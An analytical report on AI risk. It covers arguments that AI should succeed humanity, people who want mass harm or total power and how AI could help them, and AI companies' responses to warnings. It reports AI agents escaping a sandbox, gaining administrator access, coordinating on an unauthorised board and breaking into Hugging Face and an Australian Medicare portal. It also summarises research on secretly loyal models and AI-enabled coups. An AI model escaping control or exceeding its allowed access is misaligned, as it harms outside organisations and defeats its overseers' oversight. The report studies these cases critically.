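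Musk gave a harsher version in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page answered that "that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI, by Musk's account. Musk was under oath, but he had an interest in appearing as humanity's defender. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that he argued AI was safe only if kept from people trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that his own AI company was for-profit. Together, the two accounts make it likely that Page defended digital minds, but his exact words are uncertain.

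In September 2025, Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace us. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with staff of think tanks that help shape US AI policy. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and suggested that if AI could carry the flame further, we should let it.

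### The argument for replacement

Successionists differ in the details, but their reasoning usually has this structure:

1. What makes a life valuable is something like conscious experience or the ability to make moral choices, and this does not depend on biology.
2. AI could have these qualities to a far greater degree than humans.
3. A universe with more of what is valuable is better, whoever has it.
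4. Preferring humans merely because they are human is therefore a prejudice.
5. So people should let such an AI replace them, or help to create it.

Many people who reject the conclusion that AIs should replace us accept the first step in the argument for it. In Field's survey, 57% agreed that some present or future AIs may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare we should care about. But this gives us reason to treat conscious machines well, and we could do that without letting them replace us, just as we can with elephants.

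The second step depends on whether machines can be conscious, which philosophers and scientists dispute. A model trained on human writing can describe pain and joy whether or not it feels anything, so its descriptions are weak evidence of feeling. If the successors felt nothing, replacing humanity would put out Faggella's flame. One AI company researcher at the symposium told Vox's reporter that he didn't mind if humans died out, because developers had trained AI on human text and the human spirit would live on in it. But a library also preserves human text, and few people would consider it a replacement for humanity.

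Some successionists rely on enormous numbers to outweigh such doubts. Michael Druggan, an engineer at Musk's company xAI, imagined an AI with "10^100 times the moral significance of a human", according to TechIssuesToday. He wrote that trying to prevent such an AI from existing would be extremely selfish, even if it threatened the people he cared about most. If we accept that number, a one in 10^80 chance of creating such an AI would have an expected value equal to 10^20 human lives, over ten billion times the number of people alive. The conclusion would depend almost entirely on a figure that nobody can measure, and someone could use the same method to justify almost anything by choosing other figures.

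The third step is that creating new beings can make up for the loss of existing ones. Utilitarians who want to maximize total happiness may accept this. Others think that an act is good or bad only if it is good or bad for someone, and that not building a machine isn't bad for the machine, because it never exists.

The fourth step treats loyalty to one's own kind as a prejudice. Yet a mother who saves her own child before a cleverer stranger does nothing wrong, though her loyalty would not entitle her to kill the stranger for her child's convenience. Similarly, humans might have duties to conscious machines that already exist, but those duties don't oblige humans to build machines that will displace them. Sutton's comparison with children is also incomplete, because parents accept that their children will outlive them but don't have children expecting to be killed by them.

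Even someone who accepts all four steps has a strong reason to heed warnings about misalignment, because the AI that a company builds may not be a worthy successor. Faggella's argument does not support a successor that fills the galaxy with copies of some trivial object, for example. Suppose a successor built today has a 50% chance of being worthy, and a century of research would raise the chance to 60%. If a worthy successor would last a billion years, waiting would shorten that time by one ten-millionth and increase the expected value by a fifth. A successionist who wants a good successor should therefore oppose a careless race as firmly as anyone else.

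This does not apply to people who think whatever wins must be best. According to Tegmark, Page wanted to "let the best minds win". Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, speaks of having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. But a system could win because it was good at seizing resources, and that would not be evidence that it was happy or kind, any more than smallpox's success over centuries was evidence that smallpox was.

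### Consent and the people alive now

The argument for replacement also says little about the eight billion people who would have to go. Torres separates Going Extinct, the process by which humanity disappears, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Almost everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short against people's will. There are three main views of what else matters:

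- On **equivalence views**, nothing else does. Extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens.
- On **further-loss views**, extinction also destroys the value that the future would have held, such as happy lives, art and science.
- On **pro-extinctionist views**, a world without humans would be better than one with them, for instance because it would contain less suffering.

The table applies these views to three cases.

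| View | AI kills everyone and has no moral value itself | Everyone freely stops having children | AI kills everyone, but is conscious and flourishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the deaths | Not bad | Terrible, because of the deaths |
| Further-loss | Terrible, and the lost future makes it much worse | Very bad, because of the lost future | Terrible, but the AI might preserve much of the future's value |
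| Pro-extinctionist | The killing is terrible, but the result is an improvement | Good | The killing is terrible, and the result depends on why humans were a problem |

The last column shows the successionist's case, which is most attractive on a further-loss view. Pro-extinctionists are less natural allies of successionists than they seem. The philosopher David Benatar thinks existence harms those who are born, so he would hardly welcome a galaxy full of new conscious minds. He also accepts only a "dying-extinction", in which people choose not to have children, and rejects any extinction by killing. Very few pro-extinctionists have called for mass murder.

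Some successionists might likewise hope that humanity will dwindle peacefully. An extremely persuasive AI could bring this about, but if it manipulated people into having no children, their choice would not be free. The few people who built the AI also could not consent for everyone else, because a person's right to sacrifice their own life for a cause does not extend to other people's lives.

Some people who say they want to prevent human extinction may not mean that they want our species to survive. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants with at least our moral status. Under such definitions, AI could kill every living person without causing "human extinction". Greaves and MacAskill could still call this a catastrophe, but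 a company that used such a definition when promising to protect "humanity" would be promising less than most readers would assume.

### Expecting, accepting and working for succession

People who talk about succession may be making a prediction, a moral judgement or a plan. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession to AI or AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. He reasoned that humanity has no single authority that could decide how to run the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will then gain power and resources over time.

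Someone could accept every step of this prediction and still be horrified by it. Yudkowsky, for example, expects much the same outcome if nobody stops AI development. The first step is also open to challenge, because countries have sometimes restricted dangerous technologies without a world government. Even if succession is inevitable in the long run, people alive today may be able to affect when it happens and what kind of AI succeeds them.

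Sutton went beyond prediction to acceptance when he said that humanity's disappearance "would be OK", but only if humans were holding the universe back. Druggan later said that he was not against humans and did not want extinction, but thought superintelligence was "worth the risk". He is therefore closer to the executive who accepts a 5% chance of disaster than to someone who wants everyone dead.

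Verdon is working to speed up AI, and has written that his movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Not everyone who likes the movement shares this view. According to Vox, Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints" and Altman posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me", but neither remark shows a wish to replace humanity. People may back fast development because they expect it to cure diseases or make them rich.

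### Few but influential?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft and a pioneer of virtual reality, says that the people who want humanity to get out of AI's way are few "but they happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". He first raised the matter in *Your A.I. Lover Will Change You*, a March 2025 essay in The New Yorker, where he mentioned an idea he had been hearing at AI conferences, that people with children become too committed to the human species. He told the Wall Street Journal that such opinions were common in conversation among AI researchers at dinners and parties.

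Lanier knows the industry well, but his claim is an impression of a small group and may depend on which gatherings he attends. In Field, 57% thought AIs might deserve moral concern, but they were not asked whether AI should replace humanity. The symposium shows that the idea has an audience inside leading AI companies, but not how large that audience is, since some guests came to disagree. One of them, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the room he wanted AI to remain a tool.

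The claim that successionists have influence is partly right. Sutton has great prestige, which may make the view more respectable, but as Landymore notes, Sutton does not run a big technology company or design its models. Page used to run one, and as a co-founder of Google he still holds a large share of the votes at its parent company. If the reports about him are accurate, he is the clearest example of a successionist with power, but the reports describe a conversation about the distant future rather than a business decision.

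How much a small group matters depends on how many people must agree. Suppose that one in a hundred leaders at AI companies wanted AI to replace humanity. If one leader could release a dangerous system alone, the chance that this person held the view would be 1%. If three of five board members had to agree, and their views were independent, the chance that three or more held it would be about one in 100,000. But a single member who wanted this outcome, or was indifferent to it, could still decide the vote if the other four were evenly split.

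No AI company is known to have based a decision on successionism. The two clearest decisions that involve it went against it. Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist, which would make its founding partly a reaction against the view, though Fortune (2026) describes this as attributing the company's whole story to one insult. xAI dismissed Druggan in 2025 after he posted about a worthy successor, and he said the posts were the reason. His dismissal gives other employees who agree with him a reason to keep quiet, so the lack of known cases is better evidence of companies' official policies than of what their staff privately want.

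## How many people want mass harm or total power, and what AI would give them

Successionists hope that something better will follow humanity. Other people want mass death or total power, and would see AI as a tool for getting it. Nobody has a reliable count of them, because people who plan such things hide it and most who talk about it never act.

### Who would press the button

Researchers on existential risk long concentrated on dangerous technologies and wrote little about the people who might use them. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, uses two imaginary worlds to show why the users matter. In the first, nearly everybody can use weapons that could destroy the world, but the inhabitants are peaceful. The second has only one such weapon, which a quarter of the population can access, but it is more dangerous because its inhabitants are psychopaths.

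Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, imagines a "doomsday button" within everyone's reach and asks who would press it. To want human extinction, a person must be willing to die and must also want everyone else dead. This rules out most terrorists and nearly all states, whose plans require people to survive. Even a suicide bomber usually dies so that his group can live on. Torres also counts permanent collapse and permanent tyranny as existential catastrophes, and lists five types of agent who might cause one on purpose:

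- A superintelligent AI with goals of its own.
- "Idiosyncratic" actors with a private grievance, such as school shooters. Torres thinks this is probably the largest group.
- Ecoterrorists, who think the Earth would be better off without humans, or without industry.
- Religious terrorists, above all those who believe that the world must be destroyed in order to be saved.
- Rogue states, which are unlikely to want extinction but might impose a worldwide dictatorship.

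People of the same type can want different things, so Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, also sorts them by whether they want to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, set off a worldwide war, or cause extinction. Ted Kaczynski, who killed people with homemade bombs, wanted industrial civilisation to end. James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's offices in 2010, wanted humans to stop having children, and Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. A person's aim affects which weapons would attract them, since someone who wants only to end industry has no use for a weapon that would kill everyone.

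These cases are good evidence that such wishes exist, but they don't show how common the wishes are, and we can only guess whether Lee would have pressed the button. Torres found no notable group that wanted to kill everyone, including its own members. Far more people might cause a catastrophe by mistake than on purpose. The 2023 paper discusses a related idea from the researcher Luke Kemp. He argues that if a global catastrophe had already happened, those most responsible would have been a small number of powerful institutions, such as armies and large companies, that endanger everyone without wanting to.

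### What the "need for chaos" surveys measure

The nearest thing to a count of these people comes from political psychology. *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) examines why some Americans spread damaging rumours about politicians of both parties. It defines a "need for chaos" as a desire for a new beginning through the destruction of the established order, and measures it by how strongly people agree, on a seven-point scale, with seven statements. One is "I think society should be burned to the ground". Another describes fantasising about a natural disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again.

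Most people rejected the statements. In a sample of 1,004 American adults, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across eight surveys with 10,921 participants in total, Petersen and colleagues found the highest scores among people who wanted to dominate others and felt that society had pushed them aside. The researchers do not regard the need for chaos as a fixed trait, so a person's score could fall if their circumstances improved.

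An early draft, *A “Need for Chaos” and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors*, gave the much more alarming figure that chaotic motives had "some hold" in up to 40% of Americans. That number included people who merely did not disagree with the statements, according to a podcast interview with one of the researchers, *Why do some people want to watch the world burn?* (Elwood, 2021).

For *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues put the same statements to 12,250 people in four countries in December 2018 and January 2019. They then used a statistical method to group respondents who gave similar answers.

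| Group | Typical answers | US | UK | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low chaos | Disagree with almost everything | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
| Rebuilders | Lean towards tearing institutions down, but don't enjoy destruction | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Medium chaos | Near the middle on every statement | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% |
| High chaos | Agree with almost everything | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% |

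The high-chaos group averaged about 6 out of 7 on the statement about wiping out most of humanity. If 5% of American adults belonged to this group, it would have about 13 million members, which is clearly more than the number of Americans trying to kill most of humanity.

One reason for the gap is that the statement describes a fantasy about a natural disaster, and people who agree with it haven't said they would cause one. Careless answers are another problem. Arceneaux and colleagues mostly set the medium group aside because its members tended to choose the midpoint on other questions too, and in the US and the UK they often admitted to not taking surveys seriously. When a wish is very rare, even a small share of careless answers ruins the measurement. Suppose that one person in 100,000 truly wants to kill most of humanity, and that one in 100 agrees with the statement as a joke or without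 reading it. A survey of 100,000 people would then record about one sincere answer and 1,000 false ones.

Sincere agreement is still far from intent. High-chaos respondents in the US rated themselves nearly three points more likely, on an eleven-point scale, to join an illegal protest in the next few years than low-chaos respondents with similar backgrounds and politics, but illegal protest is far less serious than mass murder. In another US survey, *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, most of those who endorsed political violence were unwilling to take part in it. *Public opinion on civil war in the USA as of mid-2024* describes even stated willingness as an "imperfect" predictor of what people will do.

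Arceneaux told Science News, in *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*, that "you don't need a big group of people to create chaos". This is true of rumours, which are easy to spread, but almost nobody in the surveys has the means to kill millions of people.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the Palm Springs bomber

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, came closer than most violent groups to having both the desire to cause mass death and the means to do it. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. According to Torres, the attack killed 12 people, sickened up to 5,000, and was meant to set off the apocalypse that the cult expected. But the cult taught that its followers would survive. Mark Juergensmeyer, a scholar of religious violence, interviewed members after the attack and concluded that they hoped to live through a coming war and hold power in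 Japan afterwards. Aum was willing to kill on a huge scale, but it is not clear that it wanted to kill everyone.

The cult had money, trained scientists and several years in which the police largely left it alone, but its biological weapons programme killed nobody. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig and colleagues, 2011), a study based partly on interviews with imprisoned members, found that accidents were frequent, the agents were hard to disperse, and police pressure disrupted the work. Much of what the cult lacked was practical skill, which people usually learn from experienced colleagues. The biology trial below was designed in large part to test whether AI can take the place of those colleagues.

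Guy Edward Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, had far less. On 17 May 2025 the 25-year-old set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in the Californian city, killing himself and injuring four other people. The clinic's stored embryos survived. In recordings he left behind, he objected to having been born without his consent.

Prosecutors charged another man with supplying materials to Bartkus. According to the criminal complaint, records from an AI chat application showed that Bartkus had used it to research explosives. The accused supplier died in custody in June 2025, so no trial tested the allegations. The records are evidence that Bartkus consulted an AI system, but not that he needed it, since people had built large bombs for decades before chatbots existed. Bartkus's motive could have extended to all of humanity, but he was able to damage only one building.

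### People who want control

Hitler, Stalin and Mao were each responsible for millions of deaths, though none of them wanted to end the world. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that such leaders deserve more attention than they get. By "malevolent" they mean people who score high on narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and sadism. These traits can help someone compete for power, so they may be more common among rulers than among the public. Althaus and Baumann suggest developing hard-to-fake tests of malevolence and using them to keep such people out of the most powerful positions. No reliable test exists yet, and whoever controlled one could use it against honest rivals.

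Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, ask how AI might help a small group to seize a country. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues think that very capable AI could end this dependence, and they describe three dangers:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone.
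- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody who helps to build a system could make it serve him while it appears to serve everyone. If AI systems then design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** The leaders of one company or government project might keep the best systems for themselves, and so have better strategists, hackers and weapons designers than anyone else.

The people best placed to attempt an AI-assisted coup are heads of state, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies. Davidson and colleagues recommend designing AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for secret loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most capable systems.

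Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and the argument concerns AI systems that could do the work of an army or a civil service. Other people might also notice an attempt and stop it. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, rates a lasting worldwide dictatorship as less plausible than a catastrophic war, but says the ratings rest on intuition. However, potential usurpers are easier to identify than Torres's idiosyncratic actors. Heads of government and leaders of top AI companies are few, and they already hold much of the power they would need.

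### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

Some people in AI safety suspect that a human takeover would be worse than one by a misaligned AI. Developers reward AI systems for being honest and helpful, and can watch them more closely than anyone watches a person, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness in humans. A human ruler might also be cruel out of revenge or for pleasure, and might make stupid mistakes that a superintelligent system would avoid.

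The comparison should be between the people and AIs that would seize power, though, and these may not be typical. An AI that took over would have broken some of the most important rules its developers had tried to teach it, so its earlier kindness would be poor evidence of its real values. A person who took over would probably also be more ruthless than most people.

The disagreement depends largely on how far a person and an AI could each stray from ordinary values. Even a ruthless person usually wants some things that most people recognise as good, such as friendship or music. An AI's values might be close to ours or have nothing in common with them. Those who fear the AI more also point out that a ruler with complete security and enormous wealth would have less reason to hurt anyone. But Stalin carried out the purges of 1937 and 1938 long after he had defeated his main rivals.

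If MIRI is right that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, a human dictatorship would be less deadly, since it would leave most people alive. But a dictator could cause lasting suffering, and with AI guards he might never face a revolt. Anyone who thinks such a dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction has a strong reason to care who controls an aligned system.

### What a biology trial found

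The most studied worry about people who want mass death is that AI could teach a novice to make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested part of this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models. The participants attempted harmless tasks that together represent the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence.

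The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) and about five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The models gave no detectable advantage on this measure.

With so few successes, however, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 in favour of the AI group, so the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the success rate. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

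The trial is the best available evidence on novices, and it counts against the claim that a chatbot could already turn almost anyone into a virologist. It is weaker evidence about current systems, because participants used models from mid-2025. It also did not test trained scientists or organised groups like Aum, who might gain more because they would know which questions to ask.

Developers have since described stronger models in more worrying terms. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The statement concerns capable groups, so it does not contradict the trial of novices. No comparable laboratory trial using 2026 models appears to have been published.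 In computer security, OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level. The public version refuses advanced computer security requests.

Refusals protect people only until attackers can get an equally capable open-weight model, because they can train the refusals out of a model whose weights are published. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. By late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index of general ability with a score of 58. Xiaomi said that its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored 46.3, ahead of its open-weight rivals. This gap of about 12 points does not convert directly into months, and a general index is a poor measure of skill in biology. But unless the gap widens greatly, safeguards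 on closed models will delay attackers by months or perhaps a year or two, during which governments and suppliers could prepare other defences.

### How the factors multiply

An attacker needs more than a wish to kill. He also needs competence, access to materials and equipment, and the ability to evade detection until it is too late to stop him. If N people have the intent, and c, a and e are the shares who pass each further hurdle after passing the one before, then

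Expected number of successful attackers = N × c × a × e.

If N people want to destroy civilisation, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − c × a × e)ᴺ, where c is the share who are competent enough, a is the share of those who can get what they need, and e is the share of those who then evade detection. Bostrom guesses that about 8,000 people would destroy civilisation if they could. With that N, if c and a are each 1% and e is 10%, the chance is about 8%. The percentages are invented to illustrate how much each factor matters.

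| Case | Competence | Access | Evasion | Expected attackers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1% | 1% | 10% | 0.08 | 8% |
| AI raises competence 1.4 times | 1.4% | 1% | 10% | 0.11 | 11% |
| AI raises competence ten times | 10% | 1% | 10% | 0.8 | 55% |
| The same, but suppliers cut access to a tenth | 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.08 | 8% |
| No help from AI, but half of the competent people have access | 1% | 50% | 10% | 4 | 98% |

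The second row uses the trial's estimate for a typical task, although skill at one task is not the same as competence to carry out an attack. In the fourth row, better controls on materials cancel a tenfold rise in competence. The last row covers the case where many of the competent people already work in suitable laboratories. Their jobs give them both skill and access, so estimating each share from the general population and multiplying the two as if they were unrelated would be a serious mistake.

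AI affects competence most directly, by explaining procedures and finding mistakes. It helps much less with access, because a chatbot cannot supply a laboratory or make a supplier fill an order. It could make evasion easier or harder. An attacker who consults a chatbot doesn't have to confide in colleagues who might report him, but a company can monitor its users' conversations, and investigators later obtained records of Bartkus's chats. If he had used a model running on his own computer, no company could have monitored those conversations.

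AI may also change how many people want to cause mass harm. *Beyond Misuse*, an article on AI and political violence, argues that most research treats AI only as a tool for terrorists and neglects the grievances AI may create, for example by disrupting jobs. This fits the finding that people who feel they have lost status score higher on the need for chaos. But it is a theory about the future, and a grievance against AI companies is very different from a wish to kill everyone.

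Someone seeking total power usually lacks the necessary cooperation from other people. Suppose a president orders an illegal seizure of power that requires 20 officers to obey, and each officer independently has a 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is 12%. If AI systems that always obeyed took over the work of 15 of them, that chance would rise to 59%, even if the president and the remaining five officers were the same people.

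## What AI companies have done when warned

The companies building AI systems are usually best placed to stop a dangerous one. Since 2022 they have had many warnings from their own employees, tests and monitoring tools. Journalists and the companies have described some of these cases in enough detail to work out who gave the warning, what they knew, who could decide what to do, how quickly anyone acted and what followed. Most of the detail concerns OpenAI, partly because its agents caused the best-known incident.

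### Three earlier cases

In 2022 Microsoft tested its Bing search engine in India with an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve such tests first, but Microsoft ran Bing and could start them without asking anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not waited for the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that the chatbot was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed it.

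In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI reported that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their warning was vague and did not identify flattery as the problem. The company went ahead because automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. It began to withdraw the update three days after the release and called the launch a mistake. OpenAI promised to block future launches over doubts like the testers', even if the measurements looked good.

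In the third case, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated review flagged an account whose owner had described gun violence. According to The Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. Leaders decided that the account did not meet the company's threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, so OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later said that it would have reported the account under its revised criteria. Under looser criteria, OpenAI will also report more harmless people to the police, which was one reason for the high threshold.

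### Signs before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents, which can work on long tasks by themselves, in an isolated environment (a sandbox) meant to keep them off the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents escaped from the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to attack the company.

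OpenAI let three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit safety groups, examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

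In its own technical report, OpenAI described three earlier occasions on which employees had seen signs of trouble:

1. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board of this kind. It also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
2. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents that were using a message board and moving through the company's network during a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
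3. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that agents had gained an administrator's powers over it. They took the service offline, closed the gaps they had found and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July.

By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI did not notice for another week. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July.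 On 20 July its staff made the connection to the attack, and on 21 July the company admitted its role.

The people who responded on 27 June knew about a message board. But the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know it existed or understand why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They treated the incident as a security problem, so they repaired the software and restarted the tests. The repair did not make the agents any less ready to look for another way out. OpenAI later concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported.

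OpenAI had other evidence of this tendency. In July it described a new model that could pursue a goal for a long time. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone wanted the attack or knowingly accepted its risk. The late May observation did not reach the right people, and the on-call staff in June seem to have underestimated what they had found. Those few staff, not the chief executive, made the judgement that let the test continue. Senior leaders had decided how closely to watch the agents, and they were responsible for that decision. OpenAI's earlier monitoring did not cover every task in which models used tools, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

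OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight can make a warning look clearer than it was, particularly if it arrived among hundreds of others that came to nothing. This excuse is more convincing for the late May observation than for the 27 June alert, because by 27 June responders had investigated and confirmed that the agents were doing something they should not.

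OpenAI has since shifted the burden of proof, and now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. Under this rule, they should have stopped the test on 27 June, but only if somebody had classed the alert as severe.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But the company improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so the claim does not show how well it would catch something new.

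The outside investigators could not check how OpenAI's staff had handled the warnings, because their work was mostly limited to 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation. The account of who noticed what, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI. It is probably reliable where it embarrasses the company, but it may leave things out.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal and read unpublished statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. This was nine days before the alert that OpenAI's on-call staff decided not to act on. The company discovered the intrusion in August, while reviewing its agents' past activity because of the Hugging Face attack. It says the agent saw no personal health records.

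OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on government documents released in November. OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September, in an email to a general enquiries address. The message took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. It was OpenAI's responsibility to give the warning here, and until it did, Australian officials could not look for damage or close the security gap.

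Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted more facts before it contacted anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He agreed that Australia might not otherwise have discovered the breach. Taking a day or two to check the facts is reasonable, but a four-week delay is hard to distinguish from an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Kwon did not defend the delay. He apologised and said OpenAI had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported.

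OpenAI promised to notify victims immediately in future and extended its review of past tests back to November 2025. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### The pauses

OpenAI acted fast once it connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. That same day, 20 July, it stopped the cybersecurity test that had led to the attack. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the model at issue and others derived from it.

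OpenAI also stopped the main stage of training for its newest commercial models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI said in an August post that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

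The attack was only one reason for this pause. OpenAI also had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company had defined that level in advance in its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. The rule may therefore have helped cause the pause, though nobody can tell whether it would have been enough without the attack. OpenAI can also change such rules when they begin to matter, as Anthropic can with its promise to pause, and it was already rewriting the framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

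On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside groups and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. This response was narrower than OpenAI's, aimed at the activities most likely to go wrong, and came months after the first break-in.

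OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident but halted training, testing and most internal use of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

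OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the most advanced models now train without internet access. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

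In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the closest real case to the failed safety test that introduced the question of reckless executives, and here the leaders stopped. They gave up a major product launch, though the model is not known to have harmed anyone outside the company.

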